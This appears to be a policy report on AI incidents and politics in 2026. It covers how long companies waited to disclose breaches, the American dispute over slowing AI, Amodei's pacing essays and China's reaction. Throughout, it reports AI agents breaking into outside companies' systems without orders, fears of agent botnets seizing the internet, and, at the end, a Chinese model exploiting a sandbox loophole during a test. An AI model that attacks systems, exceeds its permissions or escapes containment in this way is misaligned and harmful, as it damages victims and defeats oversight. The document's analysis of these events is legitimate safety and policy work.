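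Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Short accounts of such pauses tend to exaggerate them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, refers to "a temporary halt in AI training". Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* describes OpenAI's partial pause in August as two weeks without any development of its models.

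Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026, and under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could therefore continue development in a close race even after finding that its safeguards were inadequate.

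This is consistent with the pauses in August if Anthropic will accept small losses but not large ones. Going a few weeks without some kinds of training did little to weaken its position, especially as OpenAI was pausing too. Keeping a pledge to stop for as long as it takes could make the company fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic withdrew that pledge before the incidents that would have tested it.

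Meta took a similar position. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry had no need for a general slowdown, citing Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement. But Meta decided how long the delay would last and what would end it, and competitors could not know whether Meta would do the same again when it had more to lose.

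### Conscience or the fear of being found out

A company might disclose evidence against its own models because its staff believe that the victims and the public ought to know, or because it expects the facts to come out anyway and wants to give its own account first. Companies with the first motive can be trusted with evidence that only they hold, but those with the second will hide whatever they think will stay secret. How long companies waited to disclose a breach after finding it offers some evidence of which motive they had.

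| Case | Company knew | Public knew | Approximate gap | Outsiders who knew before the public did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day | Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but not who was responsible |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days | Irregular and the victims that Anthropic had reached |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | 1 to 2 weeks | Irregular and The Information's sources |
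| Google | Late July | 18 September | 7 weeks | Irregular, the victims and federal authorities |
| OpenAI, Medicare | By 12 August | Late September | 6 weeks | The Australian government, from 10 September |

OpenAI acted fastest when the victim had already gone public, and much more slowly when the victim had noticed nothing, which is consistent with a fear of being found out. It did tell Australia, which might never have discovered the breach by itself. But conscience may not explain that disclosure, because the state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records, so it had good reason to expect that somebody would eventually read the Medicare transcript.

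Anthropic and Google both learned in late July that their models had broken into three companies during Irregular's tests, and both told the victims. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins publicly within a week, while Google apparently had no plans to do so. Expecting to be found out can't easily explain this difference, because about as many outsiders knew of Google's break-ins as of Anthropic's.

Anthropic may have published its incidents out of conscience, but there are other possible explanations. Its incidents were worse, and a malicious package that ran on 15 systems is harder to keep quiet than a guessed password. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company, so it gains more from candour than Google does and would lose more if someone caught it hiding a breach. And it published while people were angry with OpenAI, when its own lapse would look smaller. Meta benefited from this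 too a week later, when it could describe its breach as similar to the others.

Better evidence of conscience would come from companies disclosing incidents that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Anthropic's fourth incident comes close, since it was seven months old and the first search had missed it, but Anthropic found it while preparing records for METR, which might have found it next. Anthropic's retraction of the July account is probably the best evidence of conscience in these cases, because few outsiders could have rerun the models to show that the first reading was wrong. Anthropic did know that METR would examine the same transcripts, but it had invited METR itself, and a company that wanted to bury evidence would hardly have given outside investigators such broad access.

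Internal messages would help more because they could show whether staff at Google argued about the victims or about the chances of a leak, and what OpenAI's staff were doing between 12 August and 10 September. The papers released in Canberra provide that sort of evidence about the government but not about the company. An outsider could also take a random sample of a developer's transcripts and check whether the developer had disclosed everything serious in it. Without such a check, the known cases are a biased sample, because a company that successfully hides a breach never appears in the table.

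Australia's reporting law may eventually provide another test of whether developers have been withholding incidents. If they report many more once withholding is illegal and prompt reports earn some protection, that would suggest they had been. But companies that have to report breaches will probably also search harder for them, which could also explain the increase. The dates when developers first learned of each incident would help separate the two explanations, so the law should require companies to report them.

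## The American dispute over slowing down, September to November 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI developers to slow down, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of his two main reasons. Two days later President Trump called the danger a hoax. Politicians, investors and television hosts soon joined the dispute, and their positions did not split neatly by party.

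### Amodei's essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause had made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He had since changed his mind, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He attributed most of this acceleration to AI systems helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

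Amodei's other reason was the breach. It had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he argued that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could cause a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei also warned against treating the breach as one company's failure. He acknowledged that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents, and asked all frontier developers to act as if the breach had happened to them. This was a fairer standard than Anthropic had applied in July, when it stressed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

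He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working among their staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its competitors did.
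- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult, so they would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China and taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he expected progress to still seem fast. He hoped for an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

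OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him the same weekend and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". He then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This greatly qualifies his agreement, because withholding a release does not restrict AI that a company uses internally to build more AI. An unreleased model had carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

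Some readers were skeptical of the essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto found reactions ranging from calling the essay a marketing ploy before the offering to saying its plan went nowhere near far enough.

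### "The Hoax Buster"

Trump's first reaction, on 13 September, was fairly mild. He warned against slowing down and complained of "negative forces" predicting things that he said would not happen, but he was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*).

The next day Trump wrote a series of much angrier posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump listed the fear of AI alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking it. That day he also telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los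 Angeles, and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

China did not seem pleased, since Chinese officials and state media attacked the American warnings too. On guardrails, Trump wrote that his government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that it had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) noted that it was unclear which rules he meant. He may have been thinking of June, when the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models over a jailbreak that had hurt nobody. If so, his administration had acted on a possible misuse by foreigners, and he was now dismissing a real attack that no human had ordered. Those positions would be consistent only if he thought AI was harmless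 unless the wrong people used it.

A president also cannot restrain what he doesn't know about. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the White House would not have known sooner. Someone in Trump's position who wanted to be the guardrail would probably want Amodei's evaluators more than most people do.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, made a more careful case. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. He accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so they could form a cartel, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI had risks, but said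 that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Several conservative hosts compared the warnings to earlier ones that they considered false. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* collects examples. Sean Hannity accused Barack Obama of urging Democrats to "fearmonger AI" as they had global warming. Ben Shapiro recalled predictions that the ice caps would vanish, and Laura Ingraham was reminded of the first months of COVID. Will Cain made the best version of the comparison, arguing that exaggerated fears had set nuclear power back by half a century. Overreaction does do harm, and a society that gives up a useful technology may never find out how much it lost.

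The collection comes from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, so it is a poor guide to how common the comparison was. It also includes a conservative on the other side. At a debate held alongside the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, Joe Allen, who used to work on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" that had already "invaded other companies". His opponent, the investor Joe Lonsdale, suggested that "psyops from China" were driving complaints about AI. Both men explained AI to Republicans through something Republicans already disliked, but they reached opposite conclusions.

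### Republicans against Republicans

Many Republican politicians didn't follow Trump, though most would have in an ordinary party dispute. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against the worst risks, such as AI that helps someone make biological weapons. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed placing independent government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal "kill switch" for agents in an emergency. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, was seeking legislation with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. On 15 September Sanders and Bannon attended the same assembly in Washington about keeping AI under human control. Republican attorneys general had already sent OpenAI the harshest official letter about the breach.

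The White House was also divided, according to an Atlantic article summarised in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Chief of staff Susie Wiles and treasury secretary Scott Bessent seemed open to regulation, while commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. These are second-hand reports of private views, but they fit the administration's behaviour over the next two weeks better than Trump's posts do.

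Republicans had acted independently on AI regulation before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban.

Prominent Democrats were more united, and some attacked Trump as well as warning of the danger. Obama wanted AI at the centre of the party's agenda in Congress and in the 2028 presidential campaign. Hillary Clinton called AI "too dangerous" for partisanship, then told the administration to stop lying and stop worrying about ballrooms. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared the country to a car on a dark, wet road and suggested that Trump had "nodded off again" (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). Democrats had an obvious interest in the issue, since midterm elections were seven weeks away and voters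 were already complaining about data centres and the threat to jobs.

### What voters thought

Whether voters split by party is a separate question, and polls on AI give a partial answer. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found majorities of both parties in favour of strict regulation (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). A year later, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported general opinions of AI by party.

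Three polls taken after Trump's posts also report results by party: *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of likely voters; an AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026); and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| When | Source and sample | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
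|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Eichen and colleagues, national sample | Should the government strictly regulate AI? | 66% yes | 54% yes |
| April 2025 | Same survey | Will AI threaten the future of humanity? | 60% yes | 53% yes |
| 17–20 April 2026 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | Opinion of AI | 61% unfavourable | 53% favourable |
| 15–16 September 2026 | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | Which do you prioritise most, safety or innovation? | 80% safety | 73% safety |
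| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 76% too quickly | 54% too quickly |
| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH, national panel | Is AI good or bad for society? | 63% bad | 47% bad |
| October 2026 | Same survey | How high is the risk that AI leads to human extinction? | 40% high | 24% high |

None of these surveys shows whether Trump's posts changed anyone's mind, because no pollster asked the same question before and after 14 September and reported the results by party. In the second half of September, the gap between the parties was 7 points on one question and 22 on another, so a difference in wording could easily look like a change of opinion.

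The two most similar questions are Fox's in April, which asked for people's opinion of AI, and the October one, which asked about its effect on society. Republicans were about evenly split on both, and just over 60% of Democrats were negative on both. This suggests that the posts didn't move Republicans far, but the questions weren't identical, and Fox polled registered voters rather than all adults.

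An earlier Fox poll gives a rough baseline for the whole public. *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (Fox News, 2026) reports that 60% of 1,005 registered voters surveyed on 23–26 January thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found that 64% thought the same of AI's development. Even identical questions could not have isolated the effect of the posts, because a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, spread as widely as Amodei's essay did. Coxon had said days earlier that AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

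In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure about it. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first on the same days, many seem to have disagreed with Trump about AI without yet holding it against him. Democrats didn't benefit much either. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

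People who choose safety over innovation in a poll might answer differently if safety meant losing to China. Fox tested this in December 2025 by asking 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities in every group, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September, found that most people also wanted the US to develop AI faster than China. They wanted AI to slow down but not stop, and their views did not closely follow party lines. Most Americans apparently want both caution and a lead over China, and neither Trump nor Amodei has told them how much of one they might have to give up for the other.

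In the October poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which had already happened. The parties differed more over the risk of extinction.

### Three objections worth answering

Many of Trump's allies argued that a pause would hand China the lead. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because he expected China to overtake the United States. But Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and the objection hardly applies to his first step, since outside evaluators would barely slow a company down. It is a stronger objection to his second step, which he hoped would gain a year or two. Trump said in November that China was "one year behind". If both figures are right, even the shorter delay would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too or the chip restrictions set it back. The best reply is that a lead is of little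 use to a country that can't control what it has built, so it makes sense to give up some of the lead to gain control. This justifies a delay of months more easily than one of two years.

Sacks and Vance worried that the companies would gain from rules the companies themselves helped write. An agreement among the leading developers to limit progress would restrict competition and might well keep Anthropic and OpenAI in first and second place. Amodei had admitted that such agreements were legally difficult. The answer is for the government to set the limits and employ the people who check compliance, as it would employ the auditors under the Trahan–Obernolte bill. Companies would still lobby over the details, as they do now.

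Sacks was also partly right that a worried company could stop on its own. OpenAI had paused some training in August and would shelve a model before the end of September. But a company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge to pause in a close race. Sacks preferred product liability, the law that lets victims sue over harmful products. If fear of lawsuits had made the companies more cautious, as he suspected, the law was working fairly well. It would work less well for the disaster Amodei described, because no company could easily pay hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, and the victims would first have to prove whose agents had caused the harm.

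The third objection was that the threat is speculative. Amodei's forecast was a personal worry rather than a measurement. But part of it had already happened that summer, when agents attacked strangers' computers without orders, and only the greater ability was still to come. If nothing like it is possible by September 2027, Amodei will have been wrong, and people should trust his next forecast less. Coxon's warning about extinction is much harder to check in time, so the objection is stronger there. Comparisons with climate change don't help either side, because a bad prediction about ice caps is not evidence about computer networks.

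Other replies concerned only the motives of the people raising the alarm. Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his fellow podcasters suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. The Defense Department posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to a charitable movement in which many members worry about AI. These claims, even if true, would not change the fact that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A conspiracy theory is also very hard to correct with evidence, because a believer can count each new warning as part of the conspiracy.

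### The accord and the election

Fifteen days after his posts, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force.

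Amodei was pleased that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump could present the accord as self-policing and avoid admitting that he had adopted a weaker form of an idea he had ridiculed. The lack of enforcement is a serious weakness because the companies are rivals, and one that quietly neglects its controls saves time and money without penalty. Early in October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The choice fits Trump's view of AI as mainly a contest with foreign powers.

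On 3 November Republicans lost control of both houses of Congress and more than 40 House seats. CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* gives the reasons voters and politicians offered, and AI is not prominent among them. Three-quarters of voters thought the economy was in poor or not very good condition. Vance blamed the war with Iran, and Trump blamed the war, petrol prices and his own absence from the ballot. Data centres may have contributed to Republican defeats in some local races, but the overall result is not good evidence of voters' views on AI safety.

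Trump discussed AI that week in an interview with Ross Douthat for CBS's *60 Minutes*. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, and he was open to working on them with Democrats, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He had also been open to some guardrails on 13 September, so he had mostly returned to his position before the angriest posts, although many people thought he had changed his mind. He still thought the risk was "not nearly as real" as people claimed, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), and he agreed that racing China made the risk worth taking.

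When asked how the risk could be managed, Trump said the Justice Department had heard that the head of a big AI company was "doing something bad with AI" and had phoned him to tell him to get ready for jail. Trump wouldn't name the man, so nobody can check the story. If it is true, the government has a guardrail of sorts, but it depends on somebody informing on the company and gives other companies no rule to follow.

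Within an hour of the interview, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles, one of the officials who had reportedly been open to regulation. Later in November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and said in the same remarks that "we have to be careful", according to VOA.

### Congress after the election

By then Amodei had moved from principles for companies to principles for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Anthropic's evaluators had started work. He still thought a complete pause was neither possible nor desirable, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, a point on which he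 and Trump agreed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noted that Amodei presented the five principles as a minimum. He objected that Anthropic was itself racing toward superintelligence, and that the standards it wanted others to copy were "woefully inadequate". Even very good safety practices might not make up for how much a leading company speeds up the race.

Others in Congress wanted much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed. She was sharing a 22 November essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Two months before the essay, Meta's chief executive had seen no need for a general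 slowdown.

Her party will control both houses from January and can then hold hearings and demand documents, including the logs that OpenAI had not released. Passing a law will be harder. Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. They have a better chance of winning those votes for Thune's limited bill or for government auditors than for a ban, especially if Trump decides that these are the guardrails he doesn't mind.

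## How China answered American warnings and evidence about its own models

On 14 September 2026, the day President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down AI development. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said that spreading talk of threats served nobody's interests. A state newspaper had already called the proposal a Cold War plan against China. But Beijing did not simply deny the danger. That same month, China's internet regulator warned that AI might escape human control.

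### "Threat narratives" and "fear-mongering"

Xinhua, the state news agency, published Guo's answer in Chinese and in English. The Chinese version, Wu and Cao's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), quotes him as objecting to "spreading threat narratives of every kind", along with confrontation and vicious competition. He said that these would only interfere with the global governance of AI, which concerned the well-being of all humanity. Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), replaces "threat narratives" with "fear-mongering", which implies exaggeration, although a threat narrative can be true.

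The two reports also differ on what the reporter asked. In the Chinese version, the reporter mentioned the appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to slow down, and then Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. The English version leaves out Amodei's claim about China, so its readers see a spokesman dismissing the fear of AI. Readers of the Chinese version could think he was at least partly dismissing the fear of China.

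That second reading fits Beijing's habits. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) notes that the Chinese government answers criticism of its military spending in much the same way, saying that its development threatens nobody and that Washington wants to hold it back. But the Chinese report's headline refers to "AI threat narratives", although Guo's quoted answer doesn't include the word "AI" there. Somebody at Xinhua apparently thought he meant AI, or wanted readers to think so. The Global Times also used "fear-mongering" in its English version, so the word probably wasn't one translator's mistake.

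Guo's answer did not mention the Hugging Face breach, although it was one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow down. In November 2025, when a reporter asked about Anthropic's espionage report, the ministry's spokesman had similarly defended China and said nothing about AI.

### The Cold War reading

The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, had published its editorial the day before. The editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" that looked like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It said the essay's true aim was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to shut China out of AI governance. ABC Color adds that the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate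 a slowdown afterwards.

The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", which it would hardly have argued if it thought loss of control was a fantasy. In this report's terms, the newspaper contested the warning more than it dismissed it, because it attacked Amodei's motives and remedy but used the danger in its own argument.

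*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The essay was poor evidence of what the United States was pursuing, because Amodei runs Anthropic and holds no office, and the Trump administration rejected his main idea within two days. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the fairer point that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. American critics had been discounting the company's warnings for similar reasons since 2025.

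Two days later, the Global Times addressed the disagreement among Americans over slowing AI down. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, gathered experts who thought that both American camps wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecoms specialist Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, so Ma's claim was not literally true, but the pause lasted only two weeks, and he may still have been right that companies would not slow down significantly.

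A theory that treats both calling for a slowdown and refusing one as containment is as hard to test as the conspiracy theories of Trump's supporters, some of whom blamed China for the alarm. According to China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), Fox News had to apologise on air after a guest claimed that Chinese money was funding opposition to data centres in Utah. Chinese newspapers therefore had some reason to expect Americans to accuse China of almost anything connected with AI.

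### What the essay asks for

Much in the text supports Beijing's reading. Amodei wanted the American government to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. Stan reports that he also wanted it to act against smugglers and stop Chinese developers from using data centres in other countries over the internet. He called for better protection against the theft of models and against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

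He explained why in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because the Chinese could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Developers in democracies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

The best Chinese models score about as well on a range of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. That is much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. He did not count on China agreeing to slow down, so the restrictions on China had to create most of the time he wanted to spend on safety.

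The Global Times was therefore right that the plan would hold China back, and roughly right about the order of events. In November Amodei described his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could fairly summarise this as an offer to discuss safety while keeping China permanently behind.

But the editorial was wrong to call this a hidden agenda. Amodei had told CBS News that he held "a hawkish position on China" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*), and he had been asking for the same restrictions for months. In May, Anthropic published a paper that favoured an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and Chinese state media immediately complained about it. Liang and Hu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* that the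 company should have been calling for dialogue. In July, Amodei argued that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

In the September essay, Amodei made a new request, that American companies slow down. A desire to contain China doesn't explain this, because someone who only wanted to keep China behind would ask for the chip restrictions and tell American developers to hurry. Some Westerners, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the request would help China. The text supports the reading that Amodei feared both uncontrolled AI and Chinese power and wrote a plan to counter both.

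One sentence in the essay does deserve Beijing's suspicion. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and Anthropic had just admitted that its own models had been reckless. Elsewhere in the essay Amodei asked every developer to treat the breach as its own, but here he assumed that only American developers were careful, and he gave no evidence about any Chinese model.

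Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, sees a related contradiction in Amodei's views. Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape its makers' control, yet he expects the same AI to obey the Chinese army. Someone unsure which will happen can consistently hold both fears, but they lead to different policies. If the main danger is loss of control, China would suffer as much as anyone, and the United States would want Chinese developers to be well informed about safety. Bauschard also worries that a large American lead could tempt Beijing to act before the lead became permanent.

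The response to Chernobyl suggests that China could be expected to cooperate on safety, up to a point, with a country that is cutting off its chips. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the 1980s, and both sides still signed the conventions on nuclear accidents. But those conventions only required countries to report accidents and help each other. Amodei wanted China to accept limits on the very technology that the chip restrictions were meant to keep from it, which is a much bigger request.

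### The quarrel over distillation

The dispute over distillation had been damaging discussions of AI safety since early 2026, when the leading American companies accused Chinese developers of copying their models. In April, according to Fudan University, the White House science office issued a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a system to counter distillation together. American officials later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba by name.

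Beijing answered that distillation was common in the industry, and accused Washington of having a double standard and wanting a monopoly on AI, ABC Color reports. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted technique. Companies do routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the Americans were objecting to people who distilled someone else's model, on a huge scale and without permission. The charge of a double standard is a better answer if American companies also train on the outputs of Chinese models, as China Daily alleges in the full headline of its article.

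Amodei thought distillation could not give China better models than America's but could bring it "within a few months" of them. Stopping distillation matters to his plan because each month it cuts from the American lead is a month less for safety work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping it, since distillers can undercut the company with cheaper copies. Chinese readers could not easily tell whether safety or business concerned him more.

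A model trained on another model's outputs may pick up some of its tendencies as well as its skills. If Chinese developers have copied American models on a large scale, as alleged, they should worry more than most developers about the American incidents, though neither side has much reason to mention this.

### The regulator's own warning

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the country's cyberspace regulator issued in September, says that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend". It says that whether this could exceed human control demands attention and vigilance, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Korea Times column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke. The framework also warns that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out on a large scale, according to Mint.

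The self-accelerating trend that the Chinese regulator described is nearly the same as what Amodei called recursive self-improvement, his first reason for slowing down, though the regulator described it more cautiously. If Guo meant that such warnings are fear-mongering, his criticism also applied to a colleague.

Beijing was willing to tell foreigners that AI is dangerous. The regulator also published the framework in English, and Thorbecke thinks it was clearly aimed at Western readers. Xi Jinping told Trump that AI must stay under human control. But Beijing objected when the warning came from an American company that wanted to cut off its supply of chips.

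It is consistent to accept a danger and reject someone else's remedy for it. JD Vance had taken a similar position in Washington, but China had better grounds for it because the remedy named China as a target. The Chinese regulator accepted that the danger was real, whereas Trump, whose response Mint compares to Beijing's, called it a hoax.

This defence would be stronger if Beijing had said which remedy it would accept. Guo recommended AI that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone, which offers little guidance on what to do if AI begins to improve itself too quickly. Openness could make that problem worse, since a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The framework calls for vigilance, which is a smaller commitment than a pause in training. Chinese executives have generally not proposed slowing down for safety, and the government treats AI as a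 source of economic growth and national power.

The word "fear-mongering" also gave foreigners who read only the English statement reason to think that China saw no danger, and Americans who oppose a slowdown could cite it as proof that China would never join one. If Beijing wanted to distinguish its objection to the remedy from its view of the danger, it could have had Guo add a sentence saying so.

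Some Chinese scholars explain why safety warnings get mixed up with rivalry between states. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, told the Global Times that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. A foreign government will then treat anything the company says about safety as a move in a contest between states. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying Americans assume that others "will do to them what they would do to others".

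Liu's argument is persuasive as a description of how Chinese officials heard Amodei, who did link safety to national power in almost every part of his plan that concerned China. Zhou's argument also applies to his own side, since the Global Times assumed that an American who asks for caution must be seeking an advantage. Both were speaking to a state newspaper that was arguing against the essay and was unlikely to quote a scholar who found Amodei's warning convincing.

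The suspicion affects research. An article on a Fudan University website reports that visa refusals and restrictions on data and models have made it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work together. Some of these researchers warn that this is eroding the shared tests and evidence needed to govern AI safely. Without shared tests, each country is likely to see the other's findings about its models as propaganda.

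### Evidence about Chinese models

The companies that disclosed breaches in the summer of 2026 were all American. The closest Chinese case involves Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to The Korea Times, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely) during a cybersecurity test. Thorbecke takes this as a sign that escaping containment isn't only an American problem.

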